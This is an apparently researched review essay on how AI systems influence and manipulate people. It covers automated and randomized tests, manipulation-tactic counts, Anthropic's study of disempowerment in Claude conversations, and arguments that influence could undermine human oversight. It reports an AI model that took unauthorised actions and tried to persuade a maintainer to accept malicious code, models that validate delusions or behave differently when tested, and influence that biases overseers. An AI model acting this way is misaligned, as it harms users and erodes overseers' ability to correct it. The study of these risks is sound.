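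Trials with people are slow and expensive, so most evaluators rely on automated tests. The simplest tests count how often a model refuses a request to influence someone improperly. Others put the model in a long conversation with a simulated user and score the model's replies. Evaluators can repeat these tests regularly, and Gausen values them for showing when a worrying behaviour has appeared. But her team regards randomized trials as the gold standard, because influence also depends on who the user is, how long they talk and where they use the system. An automated grader may rate an argument as persuasive even though the reader considered and rejected it years ago.

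Simulated users can also distort the model's behavior. Akbulut and colleagues found that their model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated people than with real ones.

Capability tests tend to underestimate what a model can do, since a more determined user might get more out of it. For example, the small model in the 2025 persuasion study did much better once a reward model picked its replies, so a test without that step would have underestimated it. The estimates can also be too high as forecasts of influence outside the study, because volunteers are paid to keep reading.

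### Does it try?

Propensity tests measure how often a model manipulates someone when it has an opportunity or a reason to do so but hasn't been told to. Akbulut and colleagues review several such tests. DarkBench checks for manipulative design patterns, such as flattery and tactics for keeping the user talking. PersuSafety checks whether models refuse unethical persuasion tasks and whether outside pressure changes their answers. A newer benchmark from the AI Security Institute, RealityTest, measures whether systems disclose that they are AI when asked. Its questions are based on how real users ask, in five languages and in both text and speech.

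These tests can miss a behaviour when they don't include what triggers it, which probably happened with the model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings. A model may also behave well because it detects that it is being tested.

Models can also manipulate people in situations where nobody thought to test for it. In the summer of 2026, the AI Security Institute gave a model a cybersecurity challenge. To solve it, the model took actions nobody had authorised, including trying to persuade the human maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. A benchmark of ordinary chats would not include that situation.

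Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulation in conversations with real people about public policy. Another language model searched each reply for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or groups
- making someone doubt their surroundings
- making someone doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

When the researchers told the model to use such tactics, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. When they gave it only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive, 8.8% of replies did. The first condition imitates deliberate misuse (Google DeepMind, 2026). The second comes closer to measuring the model's propensity to use these tactics, but 8.8% is not an estimate for everyday use, because most users' assistants have no hidden goal. The researchers had checked their automated judge against more than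 5,400 human annotations, all from conversations about policy, so they reported rates only for that subject.

### Did anyone change?

Most experiments measure the effect on people's opinions. Akbulut and colleagues also measured what people did, in nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. People who discussed a policy could then sign a petition or donate part of a bonus to charity. Others divided an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a bonus on their choice. A third group chose between two food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the funds, supplements and charities, and told participants so afterwards.

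Talking with the model influenced financial choices the most and health choices the least. In the health studies, the model with only a hidden goal was less likely than a set of information cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. The cards presented their claims as focus group reviews, which may have made them unusually convincing and made the model look weak by comparison.

The model told to manipulate used manipulative tactics more than three times as often as the model given only a goal, but it mostly did not succeed more often. On policy questions, the two models' results were not clearly different. The model told to manipulate did better on a few measures in other areas. In finance it more often strengthened a choice that people already leaned towards, and in health it more often reversed one.

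Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it made them doubt their surroundings or maligned others. These are correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting. The researchers also compared many pairs of tactics and outcomes without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so some of the links could be due to chance. The number of manipulative tactics a model uses is therefore a poor guide to how much it changes people. Counting them is still worthwhile if manipulation is wrong even when it fails, as Akbulut and colleagues believe.

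Effects measured in one country may not hold in another. Participants in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in only 5 of 14. Earlier experiments on AI persuasion mostly recruited British and American volunteers.

### Searching real conversations for risk

Experiments can't show how often risky conversations occur in ordinary life, because researchers set up the conversations they measure. An AI company can look for risky conversations in its own records. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports such a search at Anthropic, covering 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025.

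Under one definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI might lead them to think, wrongly, the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure them into ranking jobs above nature when they care more about nature. Or it might draft a public comment for them that doesn't reflect what they think.

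A single conversation rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers measured disempowerment potential, which is the risk that one of these things will happen. They distinguish three kinds:

- **Reality distortion potential:** the AI could leave the user with false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion.
- **Value judgement distortion potential:** the user hands moral judgements to the AI, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
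- **Action distortion potential:** the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values, such as what to write when ending a relationship.

A doctor has this kind of potential too, because patients depend on doctors for treatment and for much of what they know about their illness. Whether it does any harm depends on how the doctor uses that position. The study's main figures are therefore counts of risky conversations and do not show that anyone's beliefs changed.

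A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations barely related to the subject, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe. It rated a conversation "none" if, for example, a user with headaches feared a brain tumour and Claude said other causes were more likely and recommended seeing a doctor. In an example of "severe", the AI treated a user's suspicion that their husband was poisoning them as alarming and urged them to leave at once, in a conversation of more than 40 messages. Role-play did not count if the user knew it was role-play. The system then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so that the researchers could study patterns without reading individual chats.

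Opus also rated four "amplifying factors", which are not disempowerment but might make it more likely. They are vulnerability, such as being in a crisis; emotional attachment to the AI; dependence on it for daily life; and "authority projection", which means treating the AI as a superior. Some users called Claude "Master". Anthropic published these approximate rates:

| What Claude Opus 4.5 rated | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
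|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450 to 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
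| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe cases are rare, but at a rate of about 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. The risk also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind (nearer 9.5% in Anthropic's own chart), compared with under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. Disempowerment potential was more common where the amplifying factors were more severe.

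Claude most often validated false beliefs that the user had already suggested, with words such as "CONFIRMED", and seldom invented them. The user then built on the reply. Most conversations with reality distortion potential escalated in this way, which fits the loop that Dohnány and colleagues proposed for delusions. Conversations with the other two kinds of potential more often stayed at the same level, as users kept asking for verdicts or scripts. In all three kinds, Claude usually gave users what they had asked for.

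The researchers also searched for signs that the potential had become real. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, and that users had acted against their own values in 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600. Some users ended relationships over beliefs that Claude had validated. Others sent messages that Claude had written, then came back to say "it wasn't me". These figures leave out users who never returned to report what happened. They may also include people who would have believed or done the same without Claude, since the researchers had no comparison group and no measure of users' earlier beliefs.

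### How reliable are the ratings?

To check Opus's ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, which made 350 ratings. Opus gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. A one-level difference can matter a great deal, since action distortion potential is the rarest of the three kinds at the severe level but the most common at the moderate level. The check used only one labeller, so it could not measure how often two people would have agreed.

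Estimates of how often rare events occur are especially sensitive to false alarms. A rate of 1 in 1,300 means about 1,140 severe cases of reality distortion potential in the whole sample. If Opus had wrongly rated 1 in 200 of the 110,233 conversations as severe, those errors would account for about 550 of the cases, or nearly half. A check on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate that low. The first filter also misses cases. In a separate test, it discarded about 12% of the conversations that had moderate or severe potential or amplifying factors. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their rates as precise estimates.

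Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited period, the researchers studied trends over time in a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics can't fully explain the increase. The sharp rise came around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase continued over several months, which a release alone would not explain.

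A change in who rates conversations, and why, could by itself raise the share of rated conversations that are risky. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 400 are complaints about basic errors and 50, or 5%, are risky. If better models cut the complaints to 100, users rate only 700 conversations, and the same 50 are about 7% of the total. Users may also have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles, and the study can't separate these explanations.

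In the same sample, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential, for each of the three kinds. They also did so for conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. Ratings fell below average only where there were signs, often users' own statements of regret, that they had acted against their values or made judgements that were not their own. Users rated whole conversations, so the ratings don't show how they would have rated a more careful reply.

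Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited them, had Claude produce up to 32 replies to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to select the best. The selected replies were disempowering about as often as Claude's replies overall. This reward model therefore did little to reduce the problem, though it did not add to it as raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might.

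### How many people a study needs

People's opinions differ for many reasons unrelated to an experiment, and a small effect is easily lost among those differences. With two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly

15.7 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Detecting an effect of 0.36, like that of the single open conversation about basic income, takes about 120 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.034, like that of eight weeks of hidden argument, takes about 13,600 per group.

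Velez and colleagues had only 1,422 people in the hidden-argument group and about 1,100 in the control group. Studies can manage with fewer people if they ask for opinions before the experiment as well as after. Someone's earlier answer predicts much of their later one, and researchers can subtract the part it predicts. This multiplies the number needed by

1 − r²

where r is the correlation between the two answers. If r is 0.8, the 13,600 falls to about 4,900. If r is 0.9, it falls to about 2,600. Without earlier answers, groups the size of those in the eight-week experiment would have given a margin of error of about 0.08 standard deviations. The published margin was about 0.035, roughly what a correlation of 0.9 would produce.

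Asking people for their views before they use an AI can affect their later answers, because they may stick to what they said a few minutes earlier or guess what the study is about. Asking weeks in advance, as the researchers did in the second autocomplete experiment, makes both less likely.

Subtle influence is also hard to study because many people never encounter it. The hidden argument had an estimated effect of 0.07 on the people it reached. Detecting an effect of that size would take about 3,200 people per group if the argument reached everyone in the treatment group. It reached only about half of that group, so the experiment needed roughly four times as many people.

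The formula also helps interpret results that show no difference. If Akbulut and colleagues divided their participants about equally, each condition had roughly 1,100 people per subject. A comparison of that size will often miss a difference of less than about 0.12 standard deviations, or 6 percentage points in the share who sign a petition. On policy questions, the study could therefore have missed a modest advantage from telling the model to manipulate.

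### What no method captures well

The longest treatment in any of these experiments lasted eight weeks, but people may use AI for decades. If a chatbot moved its users by 0.01 standard deviations a month, detecting one month's change would take about 157,000 people per group without their earlier answers for comparison. If none of that change faded, it would add up to 0.6 standard deviations after five years, which is larger than the effect of any conversation described so far. Most of the effects that researchers have followed up did fade, so influence may never build up like this. Testing it directly would mean keeping one group away from AI for years while the other group kept switching to newer models. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out around May 2025, and by that December they handled only about 0.6% of conversations with Claude.

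Influence that reaches everybody is harder still to measure. An experiment measures the difference between two groups, so anything that affects both equally disappears from the result. If AI has already moved a whole country's opinion by 5 points, partly through journalists, teachers and friends who use it, and talking to one particular chatbot adds 1 more, a perfect experiment on that chatbot would measure only the 1 point. Measuring volunteers' opinions beforehand doesn't help, because their first answers already include the 5 points. Comparing users with people who avoid AI doesn't help either, because both groups read the same news.

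Even a well-measured change may be hard to judge as good or bad. The funds in the DeepMind studies were invented and neither was the right choice, so the researchers could see that people were swayed but not whether they ended up worse off. In the Anthropic study, Claude Opus 4.5 decided which beliefs were questionable using its own judgement of the expert consensus. If it and the Claude model in the conversation held the same mistaken belief, it would have rated that belief as accurate.

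Influence on values is harder to judge than influence on factual beliefs, because the standard is what the person cares about. Sharma and colleagues used regret as a sign that someone had acted against their values, but people regret a change only if they still hold some of their old view. In a transcript, a user whose values had shifted completely would look the same as one who had thought carefully and changed their mind.

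## Has a transformation in human thinking already begun?

Some writers believe that AI has already transformed how people think, on a scale that comparisons between two groups of volunteers would miss. They often treat three separate claims as one: that people now use AI almost everywhere, that AI has measurably changed what people believe or how they think, and that people have lost some of their ability to notice and reverse such a change.

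Many people can use a technology without it changing what they think. Most people who write on a computer use a spellchecker, but few hold any opinion because of it. Even when a technology does change people's thinking, they may still be able to correct its effects. Television changed politics, but voters and regulators kept arguing about television.

### How widely people use AI

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports that more than a billion people use language models every week, but use is uneven. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 82% had used AI to look things up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Almost 40% of young Brazilians used it daily, compared with 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and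 Britain. In those three countries, nearly half had used it only a few times in the past month or not at all.

Survey results also depend on the question asked. The philosopher Émile Torres cites a study in which 72% of American teenagers used AI for companionship, more than twice Gallup's figure. The two surveys covered different ages and countries, and someone who once tried a companion app may count the same as someone who talks to one every night.

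AI has also entered institutional processes such as peer review. It wrote or heavily edited 21% of the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports that these reviews gave less weight to a paper's clarity and significance than human reviews did, and scored papers one point higher on average. Reviewers who rely on AI may already have been more generous. But if AI caused the difference, it raised the average score by about 0.2 points and favoured papers whose reviewers happened to use it. This could affect which research a conference accepts without changing any reviewer's mind.

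### The argument from motive and opportunity

The boldest version of the argument came early, in a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions*. It rests on four premises:

1. Human minds have weaknesses that someone with enough data on behaviour could find, much as hackers find flaws in software.
2. Social media companies collect such data from billions of people, down to how a finger slows as it scrolls past a post. They can automatically test which combinations of posts change behaviour.
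3. Governments want this power for information warfare. The research needs unsuspecting test subjects, so those who do it keep it secret.
4. Manipulation becomes about ten times as effective every four years.

The post concludes that the world has probably already been transformed. It describes AI safety researchers as likely targets and urges them to cover their webcams and keep smartphones out of rooms where they discuss sensitive matters.

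These premises describe an opportunity and a motive, but the post contains no measurements of anyone's beliefs before and after, and no data to support the tenfold growth. Taken literally, that rate would have made manipulation more than five times as effective by late 2026 as it was when the post appeared. The secrecy premise explains why outsiders have seen no such increase, but they would also see none if no secret programme existed, so its absence from public view isn't evidence for one.

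It is also doubtful that personal data matters much. Tailoring arguments to the listener made little difference in the large British persuasion experiments of 2025. Those experiments did not use years of scrolling history, so they weaken the claim that personal data matters without refuting it.

One commenter on the post thought a chatbot could manipulate people without any secret research, by making each person feel listened to and then using the methods of demagogues, such as simple, repeated emotional messages and pressure from fellow followers. This scenario is more plausible because those methods have worked before, and easier to check because a mass campaign of this kind would be hard to hide.

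### Which changes arrive first

*The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, makes a more cautious argument about the order of events. It compares three paths. On the first, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough suddenly produces superintelligence. On the second, AI speeds up the economy and research for some time before superintelligence arrives. On the third, which it calls "epistemics first", companies build AI into the ways people find information, make decisions and coordinate, well before anyone has a superintelligent system.

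The order matters because early changes affect who has power and how well people can judge what comes later. If superintelligence came suddenly, officials would face it with roughly the institutions they have now. On the "epistemics first" path, they would already depend on AI to understand the situation. They might understand it far better than anyone can today, or that AI might mislead them.

Forethought tentatively expects changes in how people make sense of the world to come early, but doesn't claim that a transformation has already happened. It imagines buggy, exploratory tools giving way to applications that, like social media, change how people interact without much altering the global balance of power. Later changes might be comparable to literacy or liberal democracy. By that standard, a transformation requires much more than a billion users.

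### How people could lose the power to correct course

Gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of control that Dalrymple considers inevitable, bears most directly on correction. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because institutions need human work and thought to function. If AI can do that work, institutions need people less, and deliberate steering weakens too.

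Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. That limit weakens if AI systems can also write, select and pass on ideas. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model, Meta's Llama 3.1.

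About 60% of US output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of that output. Workers who lose their wages to AI also lose the power to strike and much of their influence as customers. Total output could keep growing, so the usual economic statistics might look healthy while production served fewer human needs.

States depend on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and work as officials, and these people can refuse orders. A government that taxed AI companies and relied on automated security forces would need its citizens' cooperation much less. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less accountable to the public.

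Trying to fix one of these systems can put more strain on another. If a government distributed AI profits to replace lost wages, citizens would depend on the state at a time when it needed them less. If it regulated AI's influence on culture instead, it would gain more power over what voters think.

This is a mechanism for a future loss of control, and most of it depends on AI replacing people on a scale that has not yet happened. In the Sydney case, an idea passed from a chatbot through people to other chatbots, but Kulveit and colleagues consider the actual harm small. The claim about correction also combines two abilities that are separate in this argument, seeing a problem and reversing it. People who lost their economic and political leverage might see exactly what was happening and still be unable to reverse it.

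### A "merge" that has already begun

*The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026), published in The Nation, argues that the process is under way. The term comes from OpenAI's Sam Altman, who has described a merge of humans and machines that could begin with close friendships with chatbots. Torres points to students who hand their essays to AI, people who turn to it for friendship or romance, workers who use it as a colleague, and AI-generated songs high in the charts. Torres argues that each step gets people used to the next, and that the process becomes harder to reverse the further it goes, but thinks boycotts, protests and regulation could still stop it.

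Most of this is evidence of adoption, and some of it is weak. Torres asked a class of 350 students whether they knew of a classmate who had used a chatbot to generate an entire assignment, and two-thirds raised their hands. Many of them could have been thinking of the same few classmates. Torres also reports that Altman declared in 2016, six years before the release of ChatGPT, that the merge had begun. If he could say that then, the process is too loosely defined for anyone to say when it started.

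The argument about getting used to AI predicts that people who object to a new use of AI will stop objecting as it spreads. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries, though worry is high in Western ones. A single survey can't show whether familiarity is reducing that worry. To find out, pollsters would have to question the same people for several years.

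### Words that moved from chatbots into speech

The best evidence of a change across a whole population concerns vocabulary. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) studied words that ChatGPT used far more often than people did, such as "delve". Its latest version covers 824,634 podcast episodes up to April 2026. The researchers kept only unscripted conversations, because speakers have to think of the words themselves instead of pasting them from a chatbot as a writer can.

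For each word, the researchers built a comparison from other words that ChatGPT neither overused nor underused. Together, these words had followed a similar trend to the original word before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The researchers estimated ChatGPT's effect from the gap between the word's actual use and this comparison.

| Type of podcast | Use of "delve" 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Use in the last six months of data |
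|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 44% above the comparison | 15% below |
| Education | 32% above | 11% below |
| Business | 31% above | 30% below |
| Sample across all subjects | 9% above | 35% below |

The early rise was clearest in science and technology podcasts, and there was none in sports podcasts. It extended beyond "delve". In the science and technology podcasts, 28 of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most became more common, 13 of them clearly so. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on earlier dates, they found no such rise.

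An experiment with 496 people showed how this could happen. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed the pattern.

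This is good evidence that AI can change a habit in many people without anyone planning it. But someone who says "delve" instead of "explore" may have the same opinions as before. Yakura and colleagues ask whether ways of thinking could spread by the same route, but they can't tell from their data.

Use of "delve" later fell, after the press and social media had made the word a well-known sign of AI writing. OpenAI's newer models also used it less. Other words, including "meticulous", "boast" and "showcase", remained more common than before. If fewer people recognise those words as signs of AI, such changes in language may reverse only if somebody points them out.

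### Are speech and writing becoming more alike?

People can pick up new words without starting to sound the same. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) points out that evidence of convergence would have to show that competing alternatives have become less diverse. Yakura and colleagues found no general decline in the use of words that ChatGPT avoids, so podcast speakers seem to have expanded their vocabulary more than they narrowed it.

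The evidence of sameness is stronger for writing. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar to each other. It also describes Sourati and colleagues' study of 880,000 texts, which found that language models made writing more uniform and less complex without changing its core content. The self-driving car essays described earlier fit this pattern, since models from three companies all shifted them in the same direction, while people's own revisions varied more.

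Some of the sameness in writing is older than chatbots. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tested how well trained classifiers could identify an academic author's native language from their English. The classifiers' scores fell by 10 to 12 points between the earliest papers and the most recent. Most of that fall came around 2016, when neural machine translation spread, and the further fall after chatbots arrived could be chance. When a language model rewrote papers from each period, traces of the native language faded in all of them. Language models can therefore make writing more uniform, but earlier software may have started the trend. Since neural machine translation is itself a form of AI, AI's influence may have begun several years before chatbots.

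The 2025 review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* warns that people's perspectives and reasoning, as well as their language, could become more alike. It presents this as a serious risk that researchers still have much to learn about.

### Little sign of AI persuasion in elections

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found little sign that AI changed political opinions on a large scale in the US midterm elections of November 2026, an obvious place to look for such an effect. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with about 90% of that spending by Republicans, who lost badly. If the advertisements had caused a late swing, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

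Some campaigns also had chatbots canvass voters by text message, which is closer to the experiments in which AI beat human persuaders. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, targeting 100,000 voters would produce 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. Even if one in ten of those conversations changed a vote, the campaign would gain only 17 to 34 votes.

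Foreign propagandists seem to have done no better. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models described five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The report covers much older models, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

Simon thinks attention is the main obstacle, since people have to listen to an argument before it can persuade them. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. With $1 million, a campaign would persuade between 13,000 and 21,000 people instead of 10,000. The saving is useful but small for a technology that can produce arguments at almost no cost.

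The election results are stronger evidence against a huge effect than against a modest one. A party can lose even though its advertisements helped, and a polling error of four points could easily hide an effect of half a point. Also, most of the spending Tadepalli counts went on advertisements, which can't answer a viewer's objections. In the British experiments Simon describes, conversations with AI were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single written messages. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) agrees that AI probably doesn't yet beat professional persuaders outside the laboratory. But he adds that people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

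### What an election cannot test

Someone who thinks the transformation has begun could reply that elections test deliberate campaigns, while this change is diffuse. Suppose everyday conversations with assistants had slowly shifted most people's views on crime or taxes over two years. Pollsters would have recorded the new views along the way, so the change would surprise no one on election day. Both parties might even have adjusted their policies in response.

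Scarce attention is also less of an obstacle when people ask an AI assistant a question than when a canvasser interrupts them, because they already want the answer. The 68% of young people in Gallup's survey who had asked AI for advice presumably started those conversations themselves.

This reply shows that a diffuse change might not show up in election results, but it isn't evidence that one has happened. In the eight-week field experiment on basic income, people also chose to use the assistant, yet its hidden arguments barely changed their views, partly because basic income seldom came up. A diffuse change would also require most assistants to lean the same way. That was easier in ChatGPT's early days, when one model, GPT-3.5, dominated the market for about 18 months. People now use models from many companies, and the models' leanings might cancel out, although the essay edits suggest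 that models from different companies can lean the same way.

### Lost skills and earlier panics

Thinking can also change without any shift in opinion if people stop practising it. *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?* (Pillay, TIME, 2026) reports that the cognition researcher Sam Gilbert doubts AI will cause widespread loss of skill. People once feared that television would shorten attention spans and that Google would make them stupid, so Gilbert wants a good argument for why AI is different. He also distinguishes the incentive to use an ability from the ability itself. Maps gave people less reason to memorise routes, but they can still memorise them.

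AI may differ from earlier tools because it can summarise, analyse, generate ideas and make decisions, while notebooks, calculators and maps each took over a particular task. Another possible difference is that students who have always used AI may never acquire the skills it takes over. Bainbridge saw the same problem with the successors of the first plant supervisors. Zana Buçinca, who studies how people work with AI, told Pillay that companies expect experts to check AI's work while "killing the path to become an expert".

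When people use AI may matter as much as how much they use it. Pillay describes a study by researchers in Chicago and Toronto in which people analysed documents and wrote an argument. Those who had enough time did worse if they used AI from the start, partly because they remembered less and stuck to the model's framing. Those who thought the problem through before using AI engaged more deeply with opposing views. The study shows a real effect on thinking during a single task, but it doesn't show that anyone lost an ability. Pillay notes that researchers still lack long-term studies. Even Torres, who compares suddenly losing AI to brain damage for students who depend on it, calls the damage reversible.

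### Observations that would settle the claims

AI adoption needs the least further evidence. Surveys that repeat the same questions could show how often people use AI and what they use it for. It would be more useful to know how often people consult it before forming their own view, since the study from Chicago and Toronto suggests that AI narrows their thinking most when they do this.

Researchers could test for a change in beliefs by adapting the method Yakura and colleagues used for words. They would find questions on which the leading models' usual answers differ most from public opinion, then check whether opinion moves towards the models' answers faster than it moves on similar questions without such a gap. The best questions would be obscure ones that no party or newspaper campaigns on. If opinion also changed direction after a new model gave different answers, AI would be the likely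 cause. If opinion did not move for years on questions where the models' answers strongly favour one side, that would be strong evidence against a diffuse change.

Researchers could detect a decline in thinking skills by testing people without AI, if they had given the same tests before chatbots spread. They would also need to account for trends that were already under way, as the study of native languages shows.

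The claim about correction is the hardest to test because it requires showing that people have become worse at noticing influence. Experiments have shown that people often miss AI's influence, as most writers did with slanted autocomplete. But people also miss the slant in a newspaper or a friend's advice, so these experiments don't show a decline. Researchers would have to measure how well people notice influence from both AI and other people, and repeat the test over several years.

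Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, the share of popular content created by people, and the complexity of legislation. These measures would show growing dependence, which makes a change harder to reverse but not irreversible. Attempts to reverse the change would be more informative. For example, the machine learning conference could ban AI-written reviews, then check whether their number fell and whether reviewers gave clarity and significance as much weight as they used to. The claim would have strong support if institutions recognised that their dependence on AI was doing harm, tried to end it and repeatedly failed.

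## Is influence on people a central alignment problem?

Researchers who agree that AI influences people still disagree about how much of AI safety depends on that influence. Part of the disagreement is about what "central" means. Influence could be central because it is among the most likely causes of a catastrophe. It could also be central if it rarely caused a disaster by itself but weakened the oversight that is supposed to catch every other problem.

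### The argument in four premises

The case for treating influence as central rests on four premises:

1. Oversight of AI depends on human judgement.
2. AI can shift that judgement.
3. The shift can favour the AI system or its errors.
4. The people affected may not notice.

If all four are true, people may approve a system because it has influenced them, and nobody could tell this from the approval alone.

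Some checks depend on human judgement more than others. AI can't flatter or wear down a program that verifies proofs, but people still write the statement it checks and decide what to do when it reports a fault. Automating checks therefore leaves fewer human judgements for AI to influence, but makes each one more important.

Short conversations with AI have clearly shifted people's judgement, though most of the change in policy opinions faded within months. Eight weeks of hidden argument barely changed anyone's views. Overseers have more contact with AI output than the volunteers in those studies, but they know the subject and expect mistakes. Few experiments have tested people who oversee AI for a living.

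A shift in human judgement does the most damage when it consistently favours the AI. A reviewer who became too strict about some answers and too lenient about others would make more mistakes, but they would not consistently help the AI. Training a model on human approval did cause a shift in the model's favour, because it led evaluators to accept more of its wrong answers. There is less evidence that influence serves a model's own interests, such as staying in use. Users campaigned to keep GPT-4o, and warm models made people more inclined to think AI is conscious, but neither result shows that a model was aiming for it.

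People often fail to notice that they are being influenced, as most writers did when they used slanted autocomplete. An organisation has a better chance of noticing than an individual, because it can plant errors, compare groups and keep records of earlier judgements. The fourth premise therefore holds by default, but a careful organisation could make it less true.

Together, the four premises support the claim that influence can disable a check, but they do not support any claim about how often this happens. Someone could accept all four and still worry more about cyberattacks because they expect most shifts in judgement to be small or easy to correct.

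### Corrupted values and persuasion tools

In 2018 the researcher Wei Dai argued that even an AI that sincerely tries to help people could corrupt their values. His argument starts from a known weakness of machine learning. An image classifier that is accurate on ordinary photographs can fail on pictures unlike those it learned from, or on pictures altered to fool it. Human values may have the same weakness, leading people to make sensible judgments in familiar situations and almost random ones elsewhere.

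A helpful AI could put people in unfamiliar situations in several ways. It might give them power faster than their moral thinking could adapt, or offer them entertainment they couldn't resist. While trying to find out what they most want, it might in effect search for whatever exploits their weaknesses. When asked for help with a moral question, it might give an argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

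Dai also worried about deliberate attempts to manipulate people's values, and thought attackers would have the advantage. An attacker can easily measure success by checking whether the target has adopted the new values. A defender has to tell manipulation from useful information, and that distinction is much harder to define and therefore harder to train an AI to make. People could protect themselves by cutting off all contact with others, but they would then stop learning from them.

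Some safety researchers thought the comparison with image classifiers was too pessimistic, because people can reason explicitly and should be able to notice when a situation is strange enough to need extra care. Dai replied that explicit reasoning is often wrong in the short run, and that reasoning and intuition can fail in the same direction, as they do in cults.

*How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?*, a reply to Dai, raises a different difficulty, which is that the same change in values can be corruption under one ethical system and improvement under another. Once people have lived with AI for years, it also becomes harder to work out what they would have valued without it. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by telling a model to leave people's values as they would have been.

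Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, focused on how whole societies reason rather than on individual values. His examples included systems that test propaganda, choose people's news, chat with them, or coach a human persuader during a conversation. He expected the tools to progress slowly, defences to improve and public reasoning to decline moderately, but he did not expect the tools to drive the world insane.

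Even a moderate decline in a society's ability to notice problems could matter, because the society would sooner reach the point when it is too late to reduce the risk. Kokotajlo argued that this point is the decisive date, and that it may come well before any AI takes over. He also expected many people to use persuasion tools on themselves to strengthen beliefs they already held. He gave a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment as usually understood.

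### Barnes's estimates

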